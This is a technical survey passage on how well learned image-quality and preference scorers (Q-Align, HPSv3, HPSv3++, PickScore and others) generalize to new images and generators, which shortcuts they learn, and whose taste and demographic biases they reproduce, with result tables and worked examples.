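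If the scorer will be used to choose between images made for the same prompt, the raters should compare images instead. The same division works, with one judgement for each training pair and judgements from all ten raters for each of 200 test pairs. The ten votes also show which test pairs are close calls, so the team can report the scorer's accuracy on those separately.

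## Do the scores still match people on images unlike the rated ones?

A test on 200 images from the training collection shows how well a scorer has learned that collection, but the scorer will also be used on other images. New generators appear every few months, users write unexpected prompts, and many teams use a scorer that someone else trained on photographs. In these cases, agreement with people usually falls, sometimes slightly and sometimes to almost nothing.

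### Agreement on familiar images

Scorers trained on mean opinion scores now rank photographs like those they were trained on almost as people do. Q-Align, DeQA-Score and Q-Scorer all reach SRCCs between 0.94 and 0.95 on KonIQ. The smallest version of Q-ReAlign comes close with far fewer parameters (0.8 billion). The hosting company FriendliAI lists its SRCC as 0.935.

Preference pairs are harder to predict. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared scorers on four test sets. Their scorer, also called DiT-Reward, starts from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large instead of a multimodal LLM, but it is trained on the same mixture of pairs as HPSv3. The figures are pairwise accuracies in percent.

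| Scorer | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

Most scorers do best, relative to the others, on pairs like those they learned from. PickScore leads on Pick-a-Pic by almost four points, and HPSv3 beats every older scorer on HPDv3 by more than 11 points. Accuracy on ImageReward's pairs has improved little since 2023. The highest in the full comparison is 67.5%, from MPS, a 2024 scorer built on CLIP. That test has 6,399 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of at least 0.6 points, and the differences among the best scorers mean little.

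HPSv3 and DiT-Reward have very different architectures, but their accuracies differ by at most 1.6 points on each of the four sets, so the labels apparently matter more than the model trained on them.

Ma and colleagues reported that HPSv3 was 72.8% accurate on Pick-a-Pic, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the released model with the official marking scheme. Different treatment of ties could explain some of the gap. Since the same model's results can differ this much, a seven-point difference between two scorers tested in different papers doesn't necessarily mean that one is better.

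### Why accuracy varies between test sets

The LAION predictor doesn't use the prompt, yet it identifies the preferred image in 76.8% of HPDv2's pairs. So in most of those pairs, people prefer the better-looking image, and it's easy to tell which one that is. On Pick-a-Pic, where the images come from variants of Stable Diffusion, the same predictor gets 56.8%, the same as random guessing under that test's scoring rule for ties.

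ImageReward's pairs are also hard because some compare images that were ranked close together. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues explain that the test sorts the images for each prompt into five ranks and pairs every two images with different ranks. Choosing between the second-best and third-best images counts as much as choosing between the best and the worst.

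HPSv3 gets 97.6% of MJ-Bench's quality pairs right. These pair a clean image with a blurred or distorted one. It gets 69.0% right on the pairs that test how well an image matches the prompt.

Test sets also contain mistakes. *RubricRM* (2026) found mismatched images and wrong labels in GenAI-Bench, a set of about 1,700 comparisons of generated images. To make a cleaner version, *RubricRM* had three experts relabel the pairs and kept only those on which all three agreed with the original label. This removes wrong labels, but it also removes pairs on which people reasonably disagree.

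Testing only on pairs where people agree can raise a scorer's measured accuracy considerably. Suppose that 90% of people prefer one image in half of the pairs, and only 60% do in the other half. A scorer that always picks the more popular image agrees with a single person's label 75% of the time. If the test keeps only the pairs on which four independent judgements agree, about 66% of the clear pairs remain but only 16% of the contested ones, and the same scorer's accuracy rises to 97%. The test then leaves out most of the contested pairs, which are the ones that matter when choosing among similar images.

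### From one rating collection to another

The scorers below all learned only from KonIQ's photographs. *MR-IQA* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collects their SRCCs on other image sets. MUSIQ is a neural network from 2021, and the other three build on multimodal LLMs.

| Scorer | KonIQ | AGIQA-3K (generated) | KADID-10k (distorted) | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSIQ | 0.929 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.753 |
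| C2Score | 0.910 | 0.671 | 0.453 | 0.729 |
| Q-Align | 0.940 | 0.735 | 0.684 | 0.807 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.941 | 0.729 | 0.687 | 0.813 |

Q-Align is only 0.011 ahead of MUSIQ on KonIQ, but it's ahead by 0.105 on generated images and by 0.128 on distorted ones. A team that compared the two only on photographs like the rated ones would miss most of Q-Align's advantage. C2Score also starts from a multimodal LLM and has a lower average than MUSIQ, so starting from one doesn't guarantee that advantage.

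ReLIQS, the scorer in *Learning Where to Look and How to Judge* (2026), did worse than Q-Align and DeQA-Score on the generated images in AGIQA-3K when all three had learned from KonIQ. After training on AGIQA-3K's own ratings, it slightly outperformed a version of Q-Align adapted to the same images. Its architecture could evidently handle generated images but had lacked ratings of them to learn from.

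However, ratings of one set of generated images may not be enough to train a model to score another set. *Bridging Adversarial and Collaborative Learning for AI-Generated Image Quality Assessment* (2026) trained scorers on AGIQA-3K and tested them on EvalMi-50K, another set of generated images. An earlier scorer, MA-AGIQA, had an SRCC of only 0.29 for visual quality. The study's method reached 0.61, still well below the usual results on images like the rated ones.

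The question raters answered can affect how well the scores match people's even more than the images do. Wu and colleagues trained Q-Align's model on three kinds of ratings, separately and together. The version trained on all three is called OneAlign. The figures are Spearman rank correlation coefficients (SRCCs).

| Training ratings | KonIQ | KADID-10k | AGIQA-3K | AVA (aesthetics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
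| Image quality (KonIQ, SPAQ, KADID-10k) | 0.938 | 0.934 | 0.733 | 0.208 |
| Video quality (LSVQ) | 0.731 | 0.659 | 0.780 | 0.289 |
| Aesthetics of photographs (AVA) | 0.574 | 0.536 | 0.750 | 0.822 |
| All of these | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.801 | 0.823 |

The scorer trained on image quality matches people's aesthetic ratings only weakly, with an SRCC of 0.208. A sharp, well-exposed picture can be dull, and the scorer was not trained to mark such pictures down. The aesthetic scorer does better on quality (0.574 on KonIQ), presumably because blur and noise also make a picture less attractive.

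More surprisingly, both the aesthetic scorer and the video scorer predict ratings of generated images better than the image-quality scorer does. Wu and colleagues mention earlier findings that people's ratings of videos depend on content and aesthetics as well as technical quality. Having learned to judge content and aesthetics may help the two scorers with generated images, since a sharp image can still show a hand with six fingers.

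Training on all three kinds of ratings together matched people just as well on familiar images and better on unfamiliar ones. On AGIQA-3K, the SRCC rose from 0.733 to 0.801, although the training data still contained no ratings of generated images. Adding a collection helps most when it resembles the test images. KADID-10k and CSIQ both contain artificially distorted pictures, and adding KADID-10k to two sets of photographs raised the SRCC on CSIQ from 0.767 to 0.845.

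A large drop between two tests can also come from the second test itself. Do and colleagues use the quality scorer Q-SiT as an example of poor generalization. They quote a Pearson correlation (PLCC) of 0.85 on a benchmark they call AIGIQA-3K and 0.34 on the ratings in ImageReward's test set. In their own experiments, Q-SiT reached 0.75 rather than 0.85 on a larger set of generated images, which they call AIGIQA-30K. The same experiments show how other models did:

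| Model | PLCC, AIGIQA-30K | PLCC, ImageReward ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Q-SiT | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| ImageReward | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| HPSv3 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned for this task | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B, fine-tuned to use Q-SiT and other tools | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Every model does much worse on ImageReward's ratings, including the ImageReward scorer, which learned from the same project's annotators. Most of Q-SiT's drop is therefore shared by the other models. ImageReward and HPSv3 are at a further disadvantage because they learned only from differences between images for the same prompt, while this correlation compares scores across prompts.

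Image editing gives clearer evidence of a failure to generalize. Do and colleagues tested the scorers on 444 pairs of photographs edited in response to real Reddit requests. HPSv3 picked the preferred edit in 52.0% of pairs and ImageReward in 50.9%, about the same as guessing. The general model Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it in 78.2%, so the pairs were not too hard to judge. Q-SiT picked it in only 22.4%, far below chance, so it must have either produced many ties or consistently scored the rejected edits higher.

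### HPSv3++ and a newer generator

Most of the scorers above were trained on images from generators that are now out of date. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes an attempt to update HPSv3 for newer generators without losing what it had learned from the older ones.

The new dataset, HPDv3++, contains images from one generator, Qwen-Image, whose images were not in HPSv3's training data. The researchers generated six images for each of about 185,000 prompts. Annotators picked the best and the worst of the six, once for how well they followed the prompt and once for aesthetics, which here includes plausible anatomy and physics. Each time, the best and worst images formed a preference pair. If annotators couldn't tell the six apart, the researchers discarded the group. After cleaning, 212,000 pairs remained, 95,000 for following the prompt and 117,000 for aesthetics.

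Because the images all come from one generator, a scorer can't find the better image by recognizing which generator made it, as it often can in older datasets. The pairs also resemble the choices a reward model makes among several images from the same generator. But the best and worst of six images usually differ more than two random ones do, so the pairs are easier to judge than many real choices.

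Training on new pairs can overwrite what a model learned from old ones. To limit this, the researchers used orthogonal gradient descent. At each step, the program computes two gradients, $g_{\text{new}}$ from a batch of new pairs and $g_{\text{ref}}$ from a batch of HPDv3's pairs. A gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction ($g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}} > 0$), a step that helps on the new pairs also helps on the old ones, and the program uses $g_{\text{new}}$ unchanged. Otherwise it removes the part that conflicts:

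$$g = g_{\text{new}} - \frac{g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}.$$

Suppose the model has two weights, with $g_{\text{new}} = (3, -2)$ and $g_{\text{ref}} = (0, 1)$. Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. The formula gives $(3, 0)$. A small step using this gradient lowers the loss on the new pairs and leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. The protection is approximate because each batch contains only a few of HPDv3's 285,000 training pairs.

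A second stage adds images without human labels. For about 12,000 prompts, the researchers used images by Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Qwen-Image. For another 3,000, they used images that SDXL and FLUX.1-dev made at six points during further training. The scorer gains a capability encoder, which estimates from the images how strong their generator is and adjusts the scoring accordingly. One loss compares images from different generators. Another falls as the scores for images of the same prompt spread out. The model also continues to train on the human aesthetic labels to keep its scores from drifting away from them.

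The final scorer improved a lot on some tests and not at all on others. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | HPSv3 | HPSv3++ |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.8 | 66.0 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 72.2 | 70.5 |
| HPDv3 | 76.9 | 86.7 |
| GenAI-Bench | 70.8 | 76.3 |
| MJ-Bench, match with the prompt | 69.0 | 69.8 |
| MJ-Bench, quality | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| HPDv3++, aesthetics | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| HPDv3++, following the prompt | 73.3 | 88.1 |

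GenAI-Bench is probably the best evidence of real progress, because it comes from another project and the 5.5-point gain on it is several times the standard error. The small losses on the two oldest tests suggest that the protection against forgetting was incomplete.

### What the ablations show

The researchers also measured accuracy after each change to the model. HPSv3++ replaces HPSv3's base model, Qwen2-VL, with the newer and stronger Qwen3-VL.

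| Version | HPDv3 | HPDv3++, aesthetics | HPDv3++, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL | 76.9 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| HPSv3 on Qwen3-VL | 77.6 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| after the first stage | 76.5 | 74.7 | 79.8 |
| after the second stage | 86.7 | 79.1 | 88.1 |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. With the old labels, the stronger base model did slightly better on the old test but six to seven points worse on images by the new generator. One possible reason is that a more capable model fits the old labels more closely, including features that don't carry over. Whatever the reason, replacing the base model is not a substitute for new labels.

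But the test set favours the original HPSv3, which could account for the whole drop. During cleaning, the researchers checked every human label with two models, the original HPSv3 and Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as HPSv3++'s base model. They discarded a pair when both models disagreed with the human. The test pairs come from the cleaned data, and HPSv3 would have been marked wrong on every pair this filter removed.

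If the filter removed a share $f$ of the pairs, HPSv3's accuracy before filtering was its reported accuracy times $(1-f)$. With 10% removed, its 73.3% on following the prompt would have been 66.0%. The paper doesn't count these pairs separately from duplicates and bad prompts, but cleaning as a whole cut the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. If the filter removed one aesthetic pair in eight, and the version on Qwen3-VL had been right on half of those, the two versions would have been equally accurate before filtering. HPSv3++ probably benefits from the filter as well, since it's related to both judges.

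The first stage raised accuracy on following the prompt by 12.4 points and lowered accuracy on HPDv3 by 1.1 points. The drop is small, but the ablations don't include ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs, so they can't show how much the projected gradients reduced forgetting. The learning rate was also very low, which limits forgetting by itself.

The second stage raised accuracy on HPDv3 by 10.2 points without new human labels for the old generators, but this gain is harder to interpret. Spreading out the scores can't be the main reason, because accuracy stayed at about 77.5% when the researchers trained for 3,000 steps to maximize the spread. The comparisons between generators are a more likely cause. HPDv3 also consists largely of pairs from different generators, so a scorer can get many of them right by recognizing the stronger generator's output, without judging the individual images.

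That can't be the full explanation, because accuracy on following the prompt also rose by 8.3 points on pairs where both images come from Qwen-Image. This gain is odd, since the only human labels in the second stage concerned aesthetics. It may come from overlap between the training and test data. The 212,000 pairs use only 185,000 prompts, so some prompts must supply more than one pair, and images from a test prompt could appear in the aesthetic training data. The paper doesn't describe a split that would rule this out.

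Accuracy on HPDv3 also depended heavily on how training began. It was 77.8% when the researchers first trained the capability encoder to identify generators and then froze it, 81.8% when they left the same encoder trainable, and 86.7% when they used a randomly initialized one. Because these choices changed accuracy by about nine points, it is important to repeat the experiment and to test the scorer on generators that played no part in its training.

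### Memorized examples

A scorer that does badly on new images has overfitted in some way, but the fix depends on what it learned instead of people's general preferences. In the simplest case, it memorized individual images and their labels.

Comparing accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on unseen pairs from the same source helps show whether the scorer has memorized its training data. The unseen pairs must have different prompts, because two pairs for the same prompt often share an image. Noisy labels make memorization easier to spot. If individual voters side with the majority 75% of the time, no general rule can match much more than 75% of a large set of individual votes, so a scorer that matches 90% of its training votes has memorized some of the noise.

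An easy way to reduce memorization is to make fewer passes through the data, and large models need few. Wu and colleagues found that Q-Align reached 0.931 on KonIQ (the average of SRCC and PLCC) after one pass and its best result, 0.942, after two. NIMA, a much smaller network, needed 15 passes to reach 0.870. Ban and colleagues made only one pass through their Arena votes. Some researchers also expect models to memorize less when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained on fixed labels.

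### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with people's choices in the training data but isn't the reason for them. Unlike memorization, a shortcut can go undetected in a test on unseen prompts, because it can predict people's choices there too.

One shortcut is to recognize which generator made an image. Suppose people prefer the newer of two generators in 80% of pairs. A scorer that picks the newer generator's image and ignores everything else will be 80% accurate on those pairs and 50% accurate on pairs from a single generator. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pairs exposes the shortcut. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found a similar problem in reward models for text, which learn to recognize which chatbot wrote an answer and even which recruitment wave a rater came from.

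Visual style is another shortcut. *Follow-Your-Preference++* reports that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright, detailed images with vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim, simple images with muted ones. Both scorers learned from human choices, so at least one of these biases must come from the scorer's dataset or training method. When the study averaged the choices of several scorers, the biases partly cancelled out, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the scorers share.

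Attractive faces may be such a case. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) edited 100 base images, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, to produce 16,000 images. PickScore, MPS, HPSv2.1 and HPSv3 all appeared to favour attractive faces. The study used CLIP and the LAION predictor as controls because neither was trained on human preferences between generated images, and it concluded that the bias comes from preference training. Some edits might simply look better than others, so the researchers also tested real photographs. Raters may well like attractive faces, but favouring them is a mistake when the prompt describes a different kind of face, such as that of a tired old fisherman.

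Editing one feature of an image is a good general test for shortcuts. For example, if the prompt doesn't mention brightness, a developer can brighten the image slightly and see whether the score changes more than people's opinions do.

Su and colleagues trace the appeal of such shortcuts to the way preference pairs are built. Write the score of image $x$ for prompt $c$ as

$$r(x,c) = a(x) + m(x,c),$$

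where $a(x)$ is the image's average score over all prompts and $m(x,c)$ is the part that depends on this prompt. In an ordinary pair, the difference between the scores is

$$\big[a(x_w)-a(x_l)\big] + \big[m(x_w,c)-m(x_l,c)\big].$$

Training can increase this difference by changing either bracketed term. If the chosen image also tends to be glossier, raising $a$ for glossy images is often the easier way to do this.

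Su and colleagues added training pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect prompt. The picture of ice cream running through the city could appear once with its own prompt and once with "a river of ice cream running through a desert". Both scores contain the same $a(x)$, which cancels out, so only the match with the prompt can separate them. The researchers made 37,444 such pairs, 24% of the training mixture, from existing datasets by swapping colours, reversing spatial relations or changing a count by one, so they needed no new annotators. The resulting 2-billion-parameter scorer was 66.3% accurate on ImageReward's test, close to HPSv3's 66.8%. The method doesn't help against shortcuts in purely aesthetic judgements, because it cancels the aesthetic part of the score.

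### A scale tied to one dataset

A scorer can rank new images correctly and still give all of them the wrong level. Li and colleagues separate the two errors. For $N$ images with scores $s_i$ and mean opinion scores $\mu_i$, whose averages are $\bar s$ and $\bar\mu$,

$$\sum_{i}(s_i-\mu_i)^2 = \sum_{i}\big[(s_i-\bar s)-(\mu_i-\bar\mu)\big]^2 + N(\bar s-\bar\mu)^2.$$

The last term is the error from a shift between the scorer's average and people's average. Suppose a scorer gives a new collection an average of 3.6, people give it 3.1, and the mean squared error is 0.34. The shift accounts for $0.5^2 = 0.25$ of that. Subtracting 0.5 from every score reduces the typical error from 0.58 to 0.30 points.

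SRCC and PLCC can't detect a shift, because both stay the same when every score rises by half a point. Comparing the average score with the average human rating on a small sample of the new images can. Fifty images with ten ratings each would usually be enough to estimate the shift to within about 0.1 points. Fitting a straight line to the same sample can also correct scores that are spread too widely or too narrowly.

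This kind of error doesn't matter when picking the best of 16 images, but when filtering, a threshold of 3.5 would let through many images that people rate at 3.1.

Differences in rating scale also limit how much a scorer gains from training on several datasets. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) compared scorers trained on KADID-10k alone with the same scorers trained on both KADID-10k and SPAQ. Adding SPAQ raised the average SRCC by 1.4% and 1.7% for two scorers that learned from rankings, but by only 0.4% for Q-Insight, which learned from the rating values. The paper's explanation is that the two datasets' scales don't match. The scorers differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than DeQA-Score's comparisons within datasets.

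### Outdated generators

Even a scorer with no obvious shortcut may have learned to detect defects that newer generators no longer produce. Training on melted faces and garbled limbs does little to help it choose between two images that have neither. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ImageReward's agreement with people fell from 74.0% on HPDv2 to 58.6% on HPDv3, which includes newer generators, although differences in the photographs and raters may have contributed.

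Holding out all images from some generators during training directly tests whether the scores still match people's ratings on unfamiliar images. A random split doesn't test this, because it puts images from every generator into both the training and the test data. *Bringing Multimodal Large Language Models to Infrared-Visible Image Fusion Quality Assessment* (2026) applies the same procedure to algorithms that combine an infrared and an ordinary picture of the same scene. The researchers divided the algorithms into five groups and trained the scorer five times, each time leaving out one group and testing on it. The average SRCC was 0.628, only 0.020 below the result on familiar algorithms. This gap may overstate the drop, because the familiar result came from an average of three models. Pairwise accuracy rose on the held-out algorithms, which the researchers call an artefact, so relying on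 a single measure can be misleading here too.

It makes sense to split image generators by release date, training on images from generators released before a certain month and testing on images from later ones. This imitates how developers use a scorer. Leaving out a random generator is an easier test if the training data still includes its close relatives or its successor.

A narrow spread of scores may be a warning sign, and measuring it requires no labels. *HPSv3++* reports how much scores varied among images generated from the same prompt. Before the scorer was trained on Qwen-Image's pairs, the standard deviation was 2.79 for Qwen-Image, which it hadn't seen, and 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had. After the first stage of that training, the figures were 5.63 and 3.65. A narrow spread may therefore mean that a scorer can't distinguish an unfamiliar generator's images, but it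 may also mean that the images are similar. A wide spread doesn't show that the scorer ranks the images correctly.

Developers can address this by continuing to collect judgements. A scorer trained on Arena's votes at least starts with recent images. Developers with an older scorer can have people judge 200 pairs from each new generator they plan to use. The standard error would be about three percentage points, small enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 77% to 67%. If accuracy has fallen, they can train on a mix of old pairs and pairs from the new generator, and hold out other new pairs to check the result.

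## Whose judgement does the scorer reproduce?

A scorer trained on mean opinion scores predicts the average opinion of the people who rated its training images, which can hide strong disagreement. Suppose ten people rate three concert posters from 1 to 5, and five of them love bold colours while the other five love muted ones.

| Poster | Rating from each fan of bold colours | Rating from each fan of muted colours | Mean |
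|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | 5 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Faded | 1 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Q-Align's method would label all three posters "fair". Preference pairs also produce a tie, because the neon poster beats the plain one in five votes out of ten and the Bradley–Terry model therefore gives them equal scores. If one person raises the plain poster's rating to 4, its mean becomes 3.1, and a program that shows everyone the highest-scoring poster will pick one that nobody loves. Showing each person their own favourite would raise the average rating from 3.1 to 5.

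The AVA paper found something similar with real photographs. Those that voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional, for example because the photographer had used a technique in a new way. The AVA dataset records every vote, but as Taylor and colleagues point out, the LAION aesthetic predictor learned only from the averages.

### Who the raters were

Taylor and colleagues also traced where the LAION predictor's ratings came from. AVA's votes come from an English-language photography contest site and date from 2002 to 2012. The generated images were rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87% of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the logos. An AVA photograph has about 210 votes on average, but a typical generated image or logo has only one, so its average score is one person's opinion. The contest voters also judged photographs against a theme, and entries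 for themes such as fear got lower scores, so a model trained on those scores may learn to rate images with such moods lower.

Of the HPSv3 raters, 56% were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage for capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers". Their data can't show how experts and lay people differ, because people who often disagreed with the artists failed the entry test.

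Pick-a-Pic can't isolate differences in taste between outside judges and users of a service either, because the judges didn't know what the users had wanted.

### Differences between groups

For *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) collected 65,000 judgements from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia, with 15 to 25 raters in each region. The images showed six everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts. Raters chose the more appealing of two images and also said which looked more like a reference image. Raters from different regions agreed less about appeal than about similarity. Raters tended to prefer new, clean and colourful objects to rusty cars and dull pots.

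This is weaker evidence of cultural differences than it seems. Only one person from each region judged each set of images, so a disagreement between the African and European raters could reflect their individual tastes rather than their regions. Separating individual from regional differences would require several people from each region to rate the same images, to see whether people agree more within a region than across regions.

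There is even less evidence on age. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), small groups judged how generated images portrayed their own cultures. The paper reports high agreement in the Irish and Pakistani groups, which consisted of women of similar ages, and low agreement about demeaning images in the South Korean group, possibly because of age. But these groups were judging cultural sensitivity, not beauty.

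The wording of the question also affects how people rank images. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, 47 people ranked sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. Participants later rated how attractive each face was. They tended to rank the more attractive of the two real photographs higher under both instructions ($p = 0.0018$ for quality and $0.0006$ for aesthetics), and the effect was stronger among those who ranked by aesthetic preference ($p = 0.028$).

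The researchers then used these choices to simulate a leaderboard. When they compared attractive generated faces with less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by 124 rating points. When the real faces were more attractive, the real faces led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. One limitation is that the same people supplied the rankings and the attractiveness ratings. Good lighting could raise both, so part of the link between them may reflect the photograph rather than the face.

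### Gender, race and skin colour

An audit of a scorer compares its scores for images that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used three collections of matched images of people who differed in race or gender. On average, HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for prompts with unflattering words such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, scorers tended to give higher scores to images of whichever gender holds most of those jobs in the United States. These differences were smaller when uniforms and backgrounds gave other clues to the occupation.

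Abdel Magid and colleagues also adjusted a generator's starting noise to raise the score, without changing the generator itself. They began with noise that produced non-White people from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor". After optimization, a classifier labelled the people in 89% of these images as White when HPSv2 was the scorer, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of sexualized images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

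Part of the racial shift could come from the generator, since the researchers had to search for the unusual noise and almost any change to it might bring back the generator's default. But when they minimized the score instead of maximizing it, the people in the images mostly remained non-White. The shift therefore depended on the direction of optimization, which suggests that the scorers contributed to it.

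The bias could come from the raters, the images they saw or the base model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) helps narrow this down by testing HPSv2 and PickScore alongside CLIP, the model both started from, on images of people of different genders and ethnicities doing the same things. A preference that appears in either scorer but not in CLIP must have arisen during fine-tuning.

Skin colour alone seems to have a much smaller effect. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in 210 real portraits and 54 generated images, leaving the other pixels unchanged. The table shows how much choosing the best of four versions shifted skin tone, in degrees on a scale dermatologists use. Negative numbers mean a shift towards darker skin.

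| Scorer | Generated images | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | −26.1 | +0.2 (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3 | +4.3 |
| PickScore | −5.2 | −3.2 |
| ImageReward | −0.2 (not significant) | −1.3 (not significant) |

On real faces, the LAION predictor and PickScore gave their highest scores near the original skin tone and lower scores to lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of the background by the same amount lowered the scores about as much. This suggests that the two scorers mainly penalize editing of the picture. An audit that used only generated images would have concluded instead that the LAION predictor strongly favours dark skin.

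These results don't contradict those of Abdel Magid and colleagues, because race also involves hair and facial features, which Xu left unchanged. Xu's method can't test for bias about body shape either, since stretching a torso deforms the image.

The study of attractive faces avoided that problem by using a generative model to edit faces. Making a face chubbier lowered its score, with correlations of −0.45 for HPSv3 and −0.58 for HPSv2.1. Making it more attractive raised the score, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.68 respectively. Of the five preference scorers, ImageReward had the weakest correlation with attractiveness (0.30). The instructions to its annotators put less emphasis on personal taste, which may be why.

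The same study tested a correction for prompts that don't mention attractiveness. A second model estimates how attractive the face is, and the program adjusts the score by a multiple of that estimate. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between score and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09. However, the second model learned to estimate attractiveness from the labels of one collection of celebrity photographs, so the correction depends on those labellers' idea of beauty.

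### Style and mood

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 60 of those were Japanese woodblock prints. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to a western bias in taste. The kind of object probably matters too, since Greek and Roman art, which is mostly sculpture and pottery, had the lowest median score of any department.

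The preference for realism is clearer, because it also appears among western paintings. On WikiArt, a collection of mainly western art, the scorer gave 6.5 or higher to 539 of 4,602 cityscapes but to none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. It scored 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, that highly, compared with one of the 762 by Picasso.

A low score for an abstract painting matters less if the scorer recognizes when a user wants abstract art. To test this, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, rewrote 300 prompts to ask for unconventional effects, such as clashing colours, poor lighting or an oppressive mood. For each prompt, the scorer chose between an image made from the rewritten prompt and one made from the original. A large multimodal LLM, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which image followed the request better.

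| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

When the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 scored the angry version above the happy one only 19% of the time, which is worse than guessing. CLIP's result shows that even a small, older model can recognize the requested effects, so HPSv3's errors probably come from its learned preferences. This is partly by design, since Ma and colleagues warned their raters not to judge images only by how well they matched the prompt. Guo and colleagues accept that these scorers do what their developers intended, but object to using one standard of beauty for users who have asked for something else.

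### What happens to minority taste

Guo and colleagues also criticize HPDv3's agreement filter, because unconventional preferences are most likely to appear in the pairs that it removes. Suppose 30% of people prefer a grainy image to a clean one and the rest prefer the clean one. With one vote per pair, 30% of the labels favour the grainy image. If at least eight of nine raters must agree, the clean image wins in about 19.6% of all pairs and the grainy one in 0.04%, and the filter removes the rest, so the minority's share of the labels falls to 0.2%.

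Under the Bradley–Terry model, the clean image's lead grows from 0.85 points to 6.1. The order of the two images stays the same, but the larger lead can outweigh other qualities. For example, if the grainy image scores two points higher for matching the prompt, it would overcome a 0.85-point lead for cleanliness but not a 6.1-point lead. The real effect should be smaller because HPSv3's training mixture also contains unfiltered choices. The filter removes careless votes, but an attention check would also do this without removing people who see the images clearly and like different things.

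DeQA-Score predicts the spread of ratings as a bell curve, which has a single peak and so can't represent two groups of raters who disagree. A full histogram, like the one NIMA predicts, would show one peak at 1 and another at 5. A developer could use it to avoid treating the poster as mediocre, or to help keep such images in a filtered collection. But the neon and faded posters have identical histograms, so the scorer would need information about a particular person to decide which one to show them.

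### Adapting to a person

*PreferThinker* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a scorer that gets this information from a few images the user likes and a few they dislike. The model first writes a short profile of the user's likes and another of their dislikes, covering art style, colour, detail, medium and saturation. It then scores two new images on these five points and picks the one with the higher total. The points came from a survey in which 100 people chose the visual elements that mattered most to them.

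Few datasets contain many choices by the same person, so the researchers invented 80,000 users. Their program gave each user a random profile and added the profile's words to prompts, and a generator made images that the user would supposedly like or dislike. Training then had two stages:

1. Claude 3.7, which saw the correct profiles and answers, wrote out example assessments. After filtering, 60,000 remained, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them.
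2. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote several assessments for each case. It earned a reward for picking the right image, for using the right format and for predicting a profile close to the true one.

The table shows how often each model picked the right image, in percent. PickScore doesn't use the example images. ViPer, an earlier personalised scorer, uses them without writing a profile.

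| Model | New simulated users with one taste | New simulated users with several tastes | Real Pick-a-Pic users |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 51.2 | 56.4 | 67.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base model) | 72.0 | 64.8 | 58.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 64.9 |
| ViPer | 93.4 | 80.0 | 62.2 |
| PreferThinker | 96.4 | 92.8 | 65.7 |

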